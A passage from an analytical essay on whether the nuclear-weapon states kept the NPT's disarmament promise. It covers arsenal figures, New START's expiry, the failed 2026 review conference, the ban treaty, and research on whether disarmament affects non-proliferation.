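| Reduce the role of nuclear weapons in doctrine | 2000, 2010 | Role growing in several states |
| Report regularly, in a standard form | 2000, 2010 | Some reports, no agreed form with comparable numbers; the UK and France now publish less |
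| Work towards a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction | 1995, 2000, 2010 | No zone; a conference planned for 2012 never met |

The twelve governments judge progress inadequate, particularly on disarmament. They include American allies such as Germany, Japan and Poland, so they are hardly hostile to the nuclear powers.

The five are not to blame for every gap in the table. The test-ban treaty cannot take effect until it is ratified by 44 listed states, all of which had nuclear reactors in the 1990s. The United Kingdom and France ratified it in 1998. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, China has signed but not ratified, and Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. The other six holdouts are India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Egypt and Iran, so the five could not bring the treaty into force on their own. They have still done less than they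 could, and US ratification would make it harder for the others to refuse.

Talks on ending the production of fissile material were to take place in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body of 65 states that acts only by consensus. Pakistan has blocked them for most of the period since 2009, because a halt in production would leave India with the larger stock. Most of the five nuclear powers recognized by the 1968 treaty have stopped producing fissile material anyway, though China has made no public commitment to do so.

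The pledges that each nuclear-weapon state could carry out alone are a fairer test of its intentions. A state can publish the size of its arsenal without anyone else's consent, but the British government stopped publishing its figures in 2021, and France announced in 2026 that it would do the same. The United States also needed no partner to keep its 1992 promise not to develop a nuclear-armed cruise missile for launch from ships and submarines. It is now developing one. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) call this a direct violation of the pledge.

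### Retired and usable warheads

Headline totals of the world's nuclear weapons include both usable and retired warheads. Usable warheads, which analysts call the military stockpile, are either deployed with missiles and aircraft or held in storage for them. Retired warheads have left military service but are still intact, awaiting dismantlement. A country's total therefore falls when it dismantles retired warheads faster than it adds new ones, even if its usable stockpile is growing.

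Kristensen and colleagues give these estimates for the start of 2026. The figures for retired warheads are their totals minus their stockpile numbers.

| | Usable | Retired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | – | 620 |
| France | 290 | 80 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | – | 225 |
| India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea | 510 | – | 510 |
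| World | 9,745 | 2,442 | 12,187 |

The 1986 peak of 70,300 was also a total, so it should be compared with 12,187, a fall of about 83 per cent. L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* reports that over the year to early 2026 the total fell by 144 while the number of usable warheads rose by 141. That was the ninth consecutive annual rise in usable warheads, according to *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) from the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, an annual survey by the charity Norwegian People's Aid.

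SIPRI's yearbook puts the rise at roughly 130, but part of that comes from a new assessment of Russian forces, so a single year's change deserves little weight. These publications agree closely, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Kristensen and Korda or their colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists contribute to all of them. Most nuclear-armed governments publish almost nothing about their arsenals, so outsiders infer the numbers from missile bases, satellite images and estimates of how much plutonium and uranium each state has produced.

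The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired ones. Kristensen and Korda expect that new warheads may soon enter the stockpiles faster than old ones are dismantled, which would cause the first sustained rise in the total since the 1980s.

### New START and the new build-ups

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, meaning long-range warheads ready on missiles or counted with bombers. Both countries met the limits by the deadline of February 2018, and they exchanged data and inspected each other's bases. In September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's overview *Nuclear Weapons*. The nuclear powers kept this undertaking more exactly than any other since 1995. The treaty set a numerical limit and a deadline and provided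 for inspections, and the two sides had agreed to it because each wanted to limit the other.

New START did not limit stored warheads or shorter-range weapons, and it did not require either side to destroy any warheads. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty allowed only one extension, which Russia and the United States had already used in 2021, and it expired in February 2026.

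*Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) notes that the United States and Russia have no agreed limits on their arsenals for the first time since 1972. Daryl Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for such limits. Russia offered to keep to the old limits for another year, and at the 2026 review conference both Russia and China urged the United States to consider the offer. The American delegation proposed talks among several powers on transparency, risk reduction and testing, and pointed to China's build-up. Kimball considers the American proposal vague and fears that talks among the treaty's five nuclear powers would lead to more inaction because their forces differ so much in size.

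American officials cite China as their main reason for wanting a wider negotiation. SIPRI estimates that China's arsenal grew from around 600 warheads to about 620 during 2025, and the US Defense Department believes that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new fields of underground silos. The department has also forecast that China will have 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. Even then, China would have only about a quarter as many as either Russia or the United States has in its stockpile. China can fairly say that the two largest powers should cut first, but its rapid build-up is harder to reconcile with its promise to help end the nuclear arms race.

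The British and French changes are smaller, but they reverse a downward trend. Britain had planned to cut its stockpile to no more than 180 warheads by the mid-2020s. Kristensen and colleagues think this cut never happened, and in 2021 the government raised its ceiling to 260. In 2025 Britain announced that it would buy twelve American aircraft able to carry nuclear bombs, which would restore a role the Royal Air Force gave up in 1998. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in the number of French warheads, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the press release for its yearbook.

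Changes in doctrine also suggest a move away from disarmament. Russia's November 2024 revision appeared to widen the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons. China still promises never to use them first, but it is developing early-warning satellites and radars that could let it launch its missiles before an incoming attack lands. Britain and France declared in July 2025 that they could coordinate their nuclear forces, partly because they were unsure of American protection.

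### What the reductions prove

The nuclear powers' best defence is the size of their reductions. The United States had 31,255 warheads in its stockpile in 1967, by its own declassified count, and 3,748 in September 2023, a cut of 88 per cent. Russia has also dismantled many thousands. None of the five has carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1996, although each had tested regularly for decades. Article VI calls for an end to the arms race as well as for disarmament, and a government can argue that the Soviet-American race did end and that both sides then destroyed most of what they had built. That record seems closer to partial compliance than to a broken promise.

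Defenders can add that the later reversals have causes, such as the invasion of Ukraine, which made European governments more anxious about Russia and less willing to give up weapons. If Washington alone cut its arsenal, its allies might also feel exposed, perhaps enough to want nuclear weapons of their own.

Critics accept the numbers but dispute what they prove. Kristensen and colleagues observe that officials often credit recent arms-control agreements with the decline, although the vast majority of it came in the 1990s. By then the Cold War was over and the superpowers had far more warheads than they needed. On this argument, the cuts show that a state will discard surplus weapons, but they are little evidence that it would give up weapons it still values. The same researchers caution against comparing today's total with the similar totals of the 1950s, because modern forces are far more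 capable.

Critics therefore give more weight to what governments plan for their remaining weapons than to how many they have scrapped. All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their forces. The United States is replacing its land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, and because the new missile is delayed, the old one will stay in service until at least 2050. Kristensen and colleagues conclude that the nuclear-armed states appear to plan to keep large arsenals indefinitely, in conflict with "the objective and spirit" of the NPT. Kristensen said in June 2026 that the nuclear-weapon states were sidelining "and even walking away from" their disarmament commitments.

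Plans to buy nuclear weapons are an imperfect guide to whether a state will disarm. In the early 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union were buying weapons meant to last for decades, and within ten years they were scrapping them by the thousand. The critics' case is also stronger against China, whose stockpile is growing, than against the United States, whose stockpile is still shrinking slowly.

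A more serious weakness of the defence is that large cuts made before 1995 cannot show that the five kept promises made in 1995, 2000 and 2010. Reductions continued after each of those years, but they slowed, and by about 2017 the number of usable warheads had begun to rise. The defence therefore answers the charge that the nuclear powers did nothing under Article VI much better than it answers the charge that they abandoned their later pledges.

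In the May 2026 negotiations, the five nuclear powers declined to repeat a duty to negotiate on disarmament that they had accepted when they joined the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) reports that they kept out of the draft outcome any call for them to "negotiate" on disarmament with "urgency". The draft instead referred to "constructive dialogue" that might help future arms-control discussions.

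## Non-aligned opposition, failed review conferences and the ban treaty

Governments had objected to the treaty's weak disarmament clause for almost sixty years before the five nuclear powers removed the word "negotiate" from the 2026 draft. India objected by refusing to sign. Most other critics joined the treaty and pressed their complaint at its review conferences. After 2010 a large group of them also wrote a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons.

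### India and "nuclear apartheid"

Praful Bidwai, a journalist who campaigned against nuclear weapons, wrote in *India has shot itself in the head* (1998) that India had rejected the treaty in 1968 on principled, universal grounds and had sincerely urged rapid disarmament everywhere. He meant this as a reproach, because India had since exploded a device in 1974 that it called peaceful and had tested weapons in May 1998, days before his article appeared.

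Jaswant Singh, an adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee, defended the tests that autumn in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998), published in Foreign Affairs. The title refers to South Africa's former system of racial rule, which gave people different rights according to a status they could not change. The NPT similarly gives states different rights according to whether they had tested a nuclear device before 1967.

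Singh wrote that since independence India had sought either global disarmament or equal security for all. Even after the Cold War the nuclear powers "showed no signs of moving decisively" towards disarmament, so he argued that India could claim equal security by arming itself. He complained that the non-proliferation regime accepted the five nuclear powers' bombs while preaching disarmament to everyone else, and he asked why deterrence should work in the West but not in India. He also had a regional reason, since India lies between Pakistan and China.

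Some South Asian critics did not believe Singh. An essay in the regional magazine Himal Southasian denied that "nuclear apartheid" had anything to do with the decision, and noted that India's own doctrine had called deterrence "abhorrent". But a government can make a sound complaint for a self-serving reason, so doubts about India's motive do not refute the charge. Singh's case is weaker because India never joined the NPT. It gave up nothing under the treaty, and the five nuclear-weapon states owed it nothing under Article VI. Mexico and Egypt, which gave up the option of building a bomb, had a stronger claim.

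### Demands from inside the treaty

The Non-Aligned Movement has about 120 members, so most of the treaty's parties belong to it. At a preparatory meeting in 2024, the movement called nuclear disarmament its highest priority, according to the United Nations record. Its members have long wanted deadlines for disarmament. In August 1996, 28 states from the non-aligned group in the Conference on Disarmament proposed a programme to eliminate nuclear weapons in three phases, ending in 2020. The treaty's five nuclear powers never agreed to negotiate on it.

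The movement also wants a legally binding promise that nuclear-armed states will not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states without them. And it opposes nuclear sharing, in which NATO keeps American bombs in Europe for allied pilots to deliver in a war. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the IAEA, puts the number at about 100 bombs in five countries. *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026) reports that many non-aligned states think nuclear sharing breaks Articles I and II of the treaty, which forbid the transfer of nuclear weapons or control over them. NATO governments answer that the arrangements are older than the treaty, that the United States keeps control until the moment of use, and that allies under American protection have less reason to build their own bombs. Russia now faces a similar complaint for stationing nuclear weapons in Belarus.

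Non-aligned states also insist that disarmament must not wait for a safer world, since Article VI sets no such condition. If the treaty's duties do not depend on circumstances, however, the non-nuclear states must also keep theirs while the five nuclear powers fall short.

A smaller group, the New Agenda Coalition, has worked on the detail. Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Slovenia, South Africa and Sweden formed it in June 1998, weeks after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. Slovenia and Sweden later left. The coalition's members come from different blocs, and several have unusual standing on disarmament. Ireland and Mexico helped shape the NPT, and South Africa built nuclear weapons and then destroyed them. At the 2000 review conference, the coalition negotiated directly with the five nuclear-weapon states and obtained their "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their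 arsenals.

In its statement of 30 April 2026, the New Agenda Coalition (2026) made thirteen demands. Several ask the five nuclear powers only to reaffirm what they pledged in 1995, 2000 and 2010. Others ask for things Article VI lacks, such as detailed plans for reducing arsenals and reports from the five that outsiders can compare. The coalition also suggests targets, indicators and deadlines for measuring progress "or the lack thereof". It wants Russia and the United States to keep to the limits of New START until they conclude a new agreement.

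The coalition called the argument that disarmament must wait for better security "unconvincing and at odds" with history and the treaty. The historical record is mixed, since Washington and Moscow signed arms limits in 1972 and 1979, when they were adversaries, but made their deepest cuts after the hostility had ended.

Some states outside the Non-Aligned Movement also complain. Rauf reports that Canada, a NATO member, asked the five nuclear-weapon states in 2026 to "honour their word". Ireland (2026) told the conference that the promise of Article VI was unfulfilled and "in retreat".

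### The deadlocks of 2005, 2015 and 2022

Review conferences work by consensus, so one government can prevent an agreement. The 1980 and 1990 conferences failed largely because the nuclear powers had not concluded a ban on nuclear tests. The parties disagreed about the same issue in 1985, but they agreed on a declaration recording that most of them deeply regretted the lack of a ban and that a few held a different view.

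Disputes over disarmament were again a main cause of the failure in May 2005. The United States no longer accepted some of the thirteen steps it had agreed to five years before, and it resisted an agenda that would have made the 2000 outcome a standard for judging it. Egypt and other non-aligned states insisted on such an agenda. Iran, whose secret nuclear work had come to light in 2002, resisted criticism of its own compliance. Delegates spent more than two of the four weeks settling the agenda and the division of work, and they agreed on nothing of substance.

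The 2015 review conference failed to reach consensus because of a dispute over the Middle East. Arab states were still waiting for the regional zone free of weapons of mass destruction that the 1995 resolution had called for. The 2015 draft would have had the UN secretary-general convene a conference on the zone by March 2016, even if the states of the region had not agreed on its terms. Israel objected, though it is not a party to the NPT. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada then rejected the final text, according to Pax Christi's *2026 NPT Conference Final Report* (2026). The Arab states were also complaining about an unkept promise, but theirs concerned Israel's weapons rather than those of the five nuclear-weapon states.

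The next conference, which the pandemic delayed until August 2022, failed over Ukraine. Russian troops had occupied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant that March, and Moscow would not accept the draft's references to it. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) stresses that Russia alone blocked the agreement. Even governments that thought the text far too weak on disarmament were willing to let it through.

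Many did think so. Hassan Elbahtimy, a nuclear policy scholar at King's College London who attended the 2026 conference, argues in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026) that the clashes over the Middle East and Ukraine "masked a wide disappointment" with the drafts. The disappointed states might have blocked the documents themselves if no one else had, but in 2022 at least they gave no sign of it.

### The five drafts of 2026

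The president of the 2026 conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, tried to avoid a last-minute collapse by circulating a full draft on 6 May, in the second week. In 2022 delegates had not seen one until the final week. Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) quotes the draft's call on Russia and the United States to "commence negotiations" on a successor to New START, covering all types of nuclear weapon. Non-nuclear states mostly welcomed the draft, although many wanted it to include stronger duties and dates.

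Revised versions followed on 13, 17 and 21 May, and a final one just after midnight on 22 May, the closing day. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Clock Ticks Down*, describes how delegates spent two full sessions on 18 May without finishing their comments on the preamble. Viet then moved the talks behind closed doors. The table compares earlier wording with the final text, which was never put to a decision. The comparison draws on the United Nations' closing-day account, Rauf and Elbahtimy.

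| Subject | Earlier draft | Final draft, 22 May |
|---|---|---|
| New START | Russia and the United States to "commence negotiations" on a successor (6 May) | No mention |
| Pledges of 1995, 2000 and 2010 | The parties reaffirm that they are valid (6 May) | The parties recall them |
| The 1995 extension | Does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons (6 May) | No mention |
| First use of nuclear weapons | Language on no first use (6 May) | No mention |
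| Preventing nuclear war | The five to agree on measures, such as the lowest feasible levels of alert (17 May) | Voluntary measures to reduce the risk of miscalculation |
| Reports by the five | Interactive public discussion in every review cycle (21 May) | A "private plenary", in the next cycle only |

The row on reports may matter most to the non-nuclear states. Under the version of 21 May, each of the five would have had its own session at every review conference, and the UN disarmament office would have collected other governments' questions in advance. In *One Day To Go*, Elbahtimy (2026) called this the most concrete element of the draft, but little of it was left a day later.

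The last talks were private, so outsiders have to infer who asked for which deletion. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) says the five nuclear powers "worked together to methodically eliminate" specific commitments. Chatham House also says the five forced out the calls for negotiations. Elbahtimy writes that Viet dropped the issues he thought he could not settle, and that many non-nuclear states blamed heavy lobbying by the nuclear-armed states.

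The five wanted different things removed, each for its own reasons, and in the end none of them faced a new duty. Russia and China wanted the New START limits to continue, so deleting the passage on them mainly suited the United States, which regarded the old two-country framework as out of date. According to Rauf, Russia objected to the phrase "total elimination" and preferred "ultimate and complete elimination". He also reports that Russia alone had opposed earlier wording on artificial intelligence in the systems that control nuclear weapons, a subject that was also dropped.

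The American delegation wanted to remove support for the test-ban treaty from the text, but most parties resisted, and the final draft still called on the nuclear-weapon states to ratify it. Viet also kept a neutral mention of the separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, despite French resistance.

The conference broke down over a paragraph about Iran, which Viet had put in brackets to show that delegates had not agreed on it. It expressed concern about unresolved breaches of safeguards agreements and ended with the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on keeping a reference to Iran. Iran refused to be the only state singled out and objected that Viet had dropped a passage about the American and Israeli attacks on its IAEA-safeguarded nuclear facilities. On the last afternoon Viet announced that he would not put the document forward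 for adoption, so neither government had to block it publicly. The American delegation then proposed saving the section on the review process as a separate decision, but Russia and China refused to split the document.

The conference faced obstacles besides Iran. To satisfy Russia, Viet had removed passages on North Korea's weapons programme and on the Zaporizhzhia plant, which upset South Korea, Japan and several European governments. These disputes were not about disarmament, but Chatham House thinks one of them might have ended the conference if Iran had not.

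After the failure, Ireland said on behalf of the New Agenda Coalition that it "would have expected to see more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon States", given how much many non-nuclear states had shown. Mexico argued that dialogue among nuclear-armed states is not a disarmament measure, and that calls for it may idealise stability based on nuclear weapons. According to Rauf, the American closing statement included the line "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the five nuclear-weapon states that it was simply wrong to assume others would keep their non-proliferation duties while the five neglected Article VI.

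If the United States and Iran had settled their dispute, the parties might well have adopted the document. The American delegation said it was ready to join a consensus on it, and Russia called it a serious compromise. But its disarmament language was weaker than that of the 2010 Action Plan, which remains the parties' last agreed statement on the subject. The non-nuclear states may therefore have lost less from the failure than they would have from adoption.

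### The treaty that bans nuclear weapons

By 2026 many of these states had another treaty to turn to. The movement for it began with a sentence in the text accompanying the 2010 Action Plan, in which all the parties, including the five, expressed deep concern at the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of nuclear weapons. Norway, Mexico and Austria then held conferences on those consequences, in Oslo in March 2013, Nayarit in February 2014 and Vienna in December 2014. Doctors, scientists and relief agencies examined what a single detonation would do to a city and its hospitals, and concluded that no state or organisation could respond adequately. The five stayed away from the first two, but the United States and Britain attended the third.

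Focusing on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons gave states without them more standing in the debate. At NPT meetings the nuclear powers could speak about strategic balance, on which they were the experts. But states without nuclear weapons have as much right as any others to speak about fallout, famine and burns, and their own people would suffer from a war they had no part in. At the Vienna conference, Austria pledged to help "fill the legal gap", meaning that treaties banned biological and chemical weapons but none banned nuclear ones. More than 100 states had endorsed the pledge by the end of the 2015 review conference.

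States seeking a ban took the matter to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, so no nuclear power could block the negotiations. On 7 July 2017 the negotiating conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), or ban treaty, by 122 votes to one. The Netherlands, which hosts American nuclear bombs, voted against it, and Singapore abstained. The nuclear-armed states and nearly all of their allies had refused to take part. The treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021, after 50 states ratified it.

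Parties to the ban treaty may not develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. They may not help anyone else do so, and they may not host another state's weapons. They must also assist victims of nuclear use and testing on their territory and clean up contaminated land. A nuclear-armed state may destroy its weapons before joining, or join and then destroy them under an agreed plan. The treaty text, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), requires such a state to report to every meeting of the parties until it has finished, and leaves verification to an international authority that the parties will choose. At their first meeting, in Vienna in 2022, the parties gave states ten years to destroy their own weapons and 90 days to remove another state's weapons from their territory.

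Critics of Article VI had asked for such dates, reports and checks since the 1960s. They could write these into the ban treaty fairly easily because none of the governments negotiating it had warheads to destroy.

South Africa chaired the treaty's first review conference, held in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. The treaty now has 75 parties and 26 signatories that have not ratified, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026). Rauf's figure of 99 parties, from May, seems to include signatories. The Arms Control Association counted 73 ratifications in March 2025, so membership has grown by only two in 21 months. Forty-six other states observed the conference, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states attended. Japan and NATO's members also stayed away, according to Jiji Press' *核禁条約、再検討会議が閉幕*. Germany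 and Norway, both NATO members, had observed the 2022 and 2023 meetings.

The conference adopted a declaration by consensus, which the NPT's parties have not managed since 2010. The declaration rejects nuclear deterrence as a mistaken idea that endangers everyone. The conference also agreed on a UN-run programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

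The nuclear powers say that the ban treaty is incompatible with the NPT. They fear that it sets up a rival standard and divides the NPT's members, and France has called it destabilising and a danger to European security. Opponents also argue that it would put more pressure on democracies, where campaigners can organise, than on Russia or China. They criticise its verification rules too, under which a non-nuclear party must keep its existing safeguards but need not accept the stricter Additional Protocol.

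Supporters reply that a ban is one of the "effective measures" that Article VI requires all parties to pursue, so it carries out the NPT. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* reports that they repeated at the December conference that the treaty complements the NPT and the test ban. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, answered the security argument by saying that rising tensions make elimination more urgent. Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026) quotes him as saying that security "can never be built on weapons of mass destruction".

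The charge that the ban treaty is incompatible with the NPT looks weak after almost six years. No state has left the NPT for the ban treaty, and the ban treaty's supporters are among the most active defenders of NPT commitments. The complaint about verification also applies to the NPT, which does not require the Additional Protocol either. The objection about unequal pressure is stronger. Supporters hope to make nuclear weapons so disreputable that governments give them up, but they have few ways to reach public opinion in Moscow, Beijing or Pyongyang.

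The treaty has had modest practical influence so far. The conference's president, Xolisa Mabhongo, claimed that its norms already affect the nuclear-armed states, according to ABC Color's *Los países del tratado antinuclear ofrecen diálogo a las potencias* (2026). Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, cited as examples Britain's newly opened inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests and France's expansion of its compensation law for test victims. Both measures concern past explosions, and neither government has changed its plans for its arsenal in response to the treaty.

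### How far disarmament explains the deadlock

Relations between the great powers seem to be a better guide to the outcome of a review conference than progress on disarmament. The parties reached agreement in 1985, when arsenals were close to their peak, and in 2000, a few months after the US Senate had voted down the test ban. They agreed again in 2010, though that year they had the better news of New START. Chatham House attributes the 1985 agreement to Washington and Moscow, which set aside their differences because both wanted the treaty to work. No such understanding existed in 2022 or 2026.

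Rauf disagrees. He calls the Iranian paragraph a trigger and blames the failure on the nuclear-armed states and their allies, who had already stripped the draft of meaningful disarmament language. This explains the quality of the text well but the breakdown less well, because the non-nuclear states that disliked the text were not the ones who blocked it. American and Iranian diplomats would have fought over the attacks on Iran even if the draft had contained everything the New Agenda Coalition wanted.

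The shortfall did make the failure easier to accept. Elbahtimy noticed "widespread indifference" to the draft among governments that usually support the treaty. Such governments have little reason to press Tehran or Washington to save a document from which they gain almost nothing. It is impossible to know how much their pressure would have achieved.

Disarmament disputes were therefore a main cause of the failed review conferences of 1980, 1990 and 2005, and a background condition in the failures of 2015, 2022 and 2026. They explain the ban treaty much more directly. The consensus rule at review conferences gives each of the five nuclear powers a veto over any criticism of its own record. After facing this veto for decades, other states moved to a forum where they could outvote the nuclear powers, but the treaty they adopted there binds only the governments that join it.

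## Whether the unmet promise weakened non-proliferation

The NPT exists mainly to stop more states from building nuclear weapons, and it could survive many failed conferences if it still did that. The unmet disarmament promise could have damaged the treaty by leading more states to decide to build the bomb, or by making states that don't want one less willing to help stop others, for example by accepting stricter inspections or backing sanctions.

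Counting nuclear-armed states is easier than measuring willingness to help. Nine states have the bomb, fewer than the 15 to 25 that Kennedy feared there would be in the 1970s. More than 30 states have explored the nuclear option, according to *Durable institution under fire?*, an article on the treaty's prospects as American dominance fades. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, has listed 22 states that gave up weapons programmes, plans for them, or weapons on their territory. Six of them, including Egypt, Italy and Sweden, stopped in the 1960s, and 16, including Brazil, South Korea and South Africa, have stopped since the late 1970s. When Carnegie compiled the list, it counted only North Korea and Iran as states that had begun seeking a weapons capability since the late 1970s and had not stopped.

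The unmet promise did not lead many more states to build nuclear weapons. That doesn't prove the promise was irrelevant, because even fewer might have built them if the five nuclear powers had disarmed. The forecasts of the 1960s also tended to count states that could build a bomb, and many of those may never have wanted one.

### Knopf's account of linkage

Linkage is the claim that progress on disarmament by the nuclear-weapon states affects other states' support for non-proliferation. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf noticed that people asserted or denied it as if the answer were obvious, so he tried to collect every argument on both sides. He sorted them into five groups in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (Knopf 2012) and summarised the results the next year in an International Security policy brief, *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*.

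Knopf separates direct from indirect linkage. In a direct link, something a nuclear power does with its weapons prompts another state to seek its own. In an indirect link, states that resent the broken promise refuse to help enforce the rules, which makes it easier for some other state to build a bomb. The resentful states need not seek weapons themselves, so a researcher who studies only the states that did could miss the indirect effect.

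Opponents of linkage also make two different claims. Most say there is no link, because other things drive states to seek the bomb. Some predict that disarmament would make proliferation more likely. They fear that if the United States cut its arsenal, allies that rely on American protection might want weapons of their own.

Knopf's five sources of linkage are security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology, and each can supply arguments for or against linkage. On security, a state's regional rival is sometimes one of the five nuclear powers, which weakens the sceptical argument that states worry about regional rivals and not about the five. Indian elites, for example, often cite China's weapons as a reason India needed the bomb. Institutions matter because the treaty's meetings give non-nuclear states a place to trade cooperation for disarmament. Norms matter if one party's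 broken promise weakens the others' sense that they must keep theirs. In domestic politics, officials who want a bomb could use the nuclear powers' conduct to win an argument at home. Psychology concerns how individual leaders react, including to treatment they think unfair.

Knopf reasons that the arguments for and against linkage show each other's limits, so "no linkage" cannot hold everywhere and some linkage probably exists, with a strength that depends on circumstances. But if the case against linkage fails for some states, linkage is only possible for those states, and it would still take evidence to show that it happened and how much it mattered. Knopf concludes that signs of commitment to disarmament would tend to strengthen support for non-proliferation, that the effect is "likely to be modest", and that many other things influence what states decide.

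Knopf also thinks that both sides often look at the wrong evidence. American officials point to the warheads they have scrapped, while non-nuclear states care more about whether the nuclear powers mean to keep their weapons indefinitely. He therefore thinks US ratification of the test ban would be a stronger signal than another round of cuts. He cites his own research project on security guarantees as evidence against the reverse link. It found that allies judge an American guarantee more by the quality of the relationship, the extent of defence cooperation and the channels for consultation than by the size of the arsenal.

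### Kroenig's test of arsenal size

Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, looked for linkage in historical data. *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation* (Kroenig, 2016) compares the size of the US arsenal from 1945 to 2011 with whether other states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, whether they gave sensitive nuclear assistance to non-nuclear states, and how they voted on non-proliferation in the UN Security Council.

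He found no evidence of a relationship between the arsenal and any of these outcomes. The results held when he measured American nuclear weapons in other ways and when he examined subsets of the data. He argues that security, economic and political factors drive decisions about non-proliferation, and that US nuclear posture explains little else once a researcher accounts for them. Two years earlier, Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) had written that there was "little systematic evidence" that nuclear postures and policies meaningfully affect the spread of nuclear weapons.

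The American stockpile rose and then fell by tens of thousands of warheads in those years. If other governments responded strongly to the number of warheads, a change that large should have had some detectable effect. Kroenig also found no sign that a smaller American arsenal pushed other states towards the bomb, which counts against the view that cuts encourage proliferation.

But arsenal size is a poor measure of whether the nuclear powers kept their promise, because it does not capture the intent that Knopf thinks other states look for. The data begin 25 years before the treaty took effect, when the United States had made no promise under Article VI. They also cover only one of the five nuclear-weapon states.

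The outcomes Kroenig tested also have limits. Only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, so even a real effect would be hard to detect. Security Council votes involve 15 members at a time and concern cases serious enough to reach the Council. Indirect linkage would more likely appear in less prominent decisions, such as whether to accept a new inspection agreement, which Kroenig did not test. His study is therefore strong evidence against the idea that cutting warheads by itself prevents proliferation, but much weaker evidence against the idea that a broken promise somewhat reduces cooperation under the treaty.

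### Ford's argument that disarmament earns little

Christopher Ford, the former American official who argued that Article VI requires only negotiation, also disputes the link between disarmament and non-proliferation. Ford (2009), in *Nuclear Disarmament, Nonproliferation, and the "Credibility Thesis"*, describes a common belief that other states would cooperate more against proliferation if the nuclear powers showed that they were serious about disarmament. He doubts both assumptions behind this belief, that the nuclear powers, above all the United States, lack credibility on disarmament and that closing this gap would bring much wider support against proliferation.

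President Barack Obama seemed to put the belief into practice in a speech in Prague in April 2009, when he committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons. Ford (2010) assessed the results eighteen months later in *Disarmament Versus Nonproliferation?*. He allowed that the American emphasis on disarmament might have helped governments agree on a final document at the 2010 review conference. But he saw little in the document that strengthened non-proliferation, and it did not mention the crisis over Iran's nuclear programme. He attributed the Security Council's tougher sanctions on Iran to Iran's own behaviour, including a secret enrichment plant near Qom that came to light in 2009. He also doubted that American talk of abolition had led Russia and China to back the sanctions, since in his view neither had any interest in abolishing nuclear weapons.

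In *The NPT Review Process and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, a later essay on his New Paradigms Forum website, Ford added that the delegations most interested in disarmament had hardly changed their positions at the 2010 conference, still demanding the fastest possible disarmament and resisting tough non-proliferation measures.

Ford anticipated the reply that the United States had not disarmed enough. He called this argument unfalsifiable because, until the last warhead is gone, someone can always blame the remaining ones. Senior diplomats such as Sergio Duarte of Brazil and Abdul Minty of South Africa had told him that earlier cuts brought no cooperation because the United States had not made them for the right reasons. He took this as proof that people who promise future cooperation in return for disarmament will always have an excuse not to deliver it.

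He has a point about incentives, since a government that wants to avoid inspections gains from setting a standard that nobody can meet. But what Duarte and Minty told him closely matches Knopf's observation that non-nuclear states look for intent. Intent has visible signs, and the parties listed several in the thirteen steps of 2000. If the United States ratified the test ban, for instance, researchers could see whether other governments then accepted more obligations.

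Ford's account also suggests that 2009 and 2010 were a weak test. He was pleased that American policy had changed so little. The Obama administration had rejected a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, kept its bombs in Europe and recommitted itself to modernising its nuclear infrastructure, and the new treaty with Russia made only minor cuts. The episode shows that a change of language achieved little in a year and a half. The record of the previous two decades is mixed. Ford says that proliferation problems got worse on the whole while arsenals shrank. Scheinman (2021) records failures in the 1990s, including the Indian and Pakistani tests, but also successes such as the treaty's indefinite extension, stricter inspection rules, tighter export controls and South Africa's decision to give up its bombs.

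### A bargain enforced by a cartel

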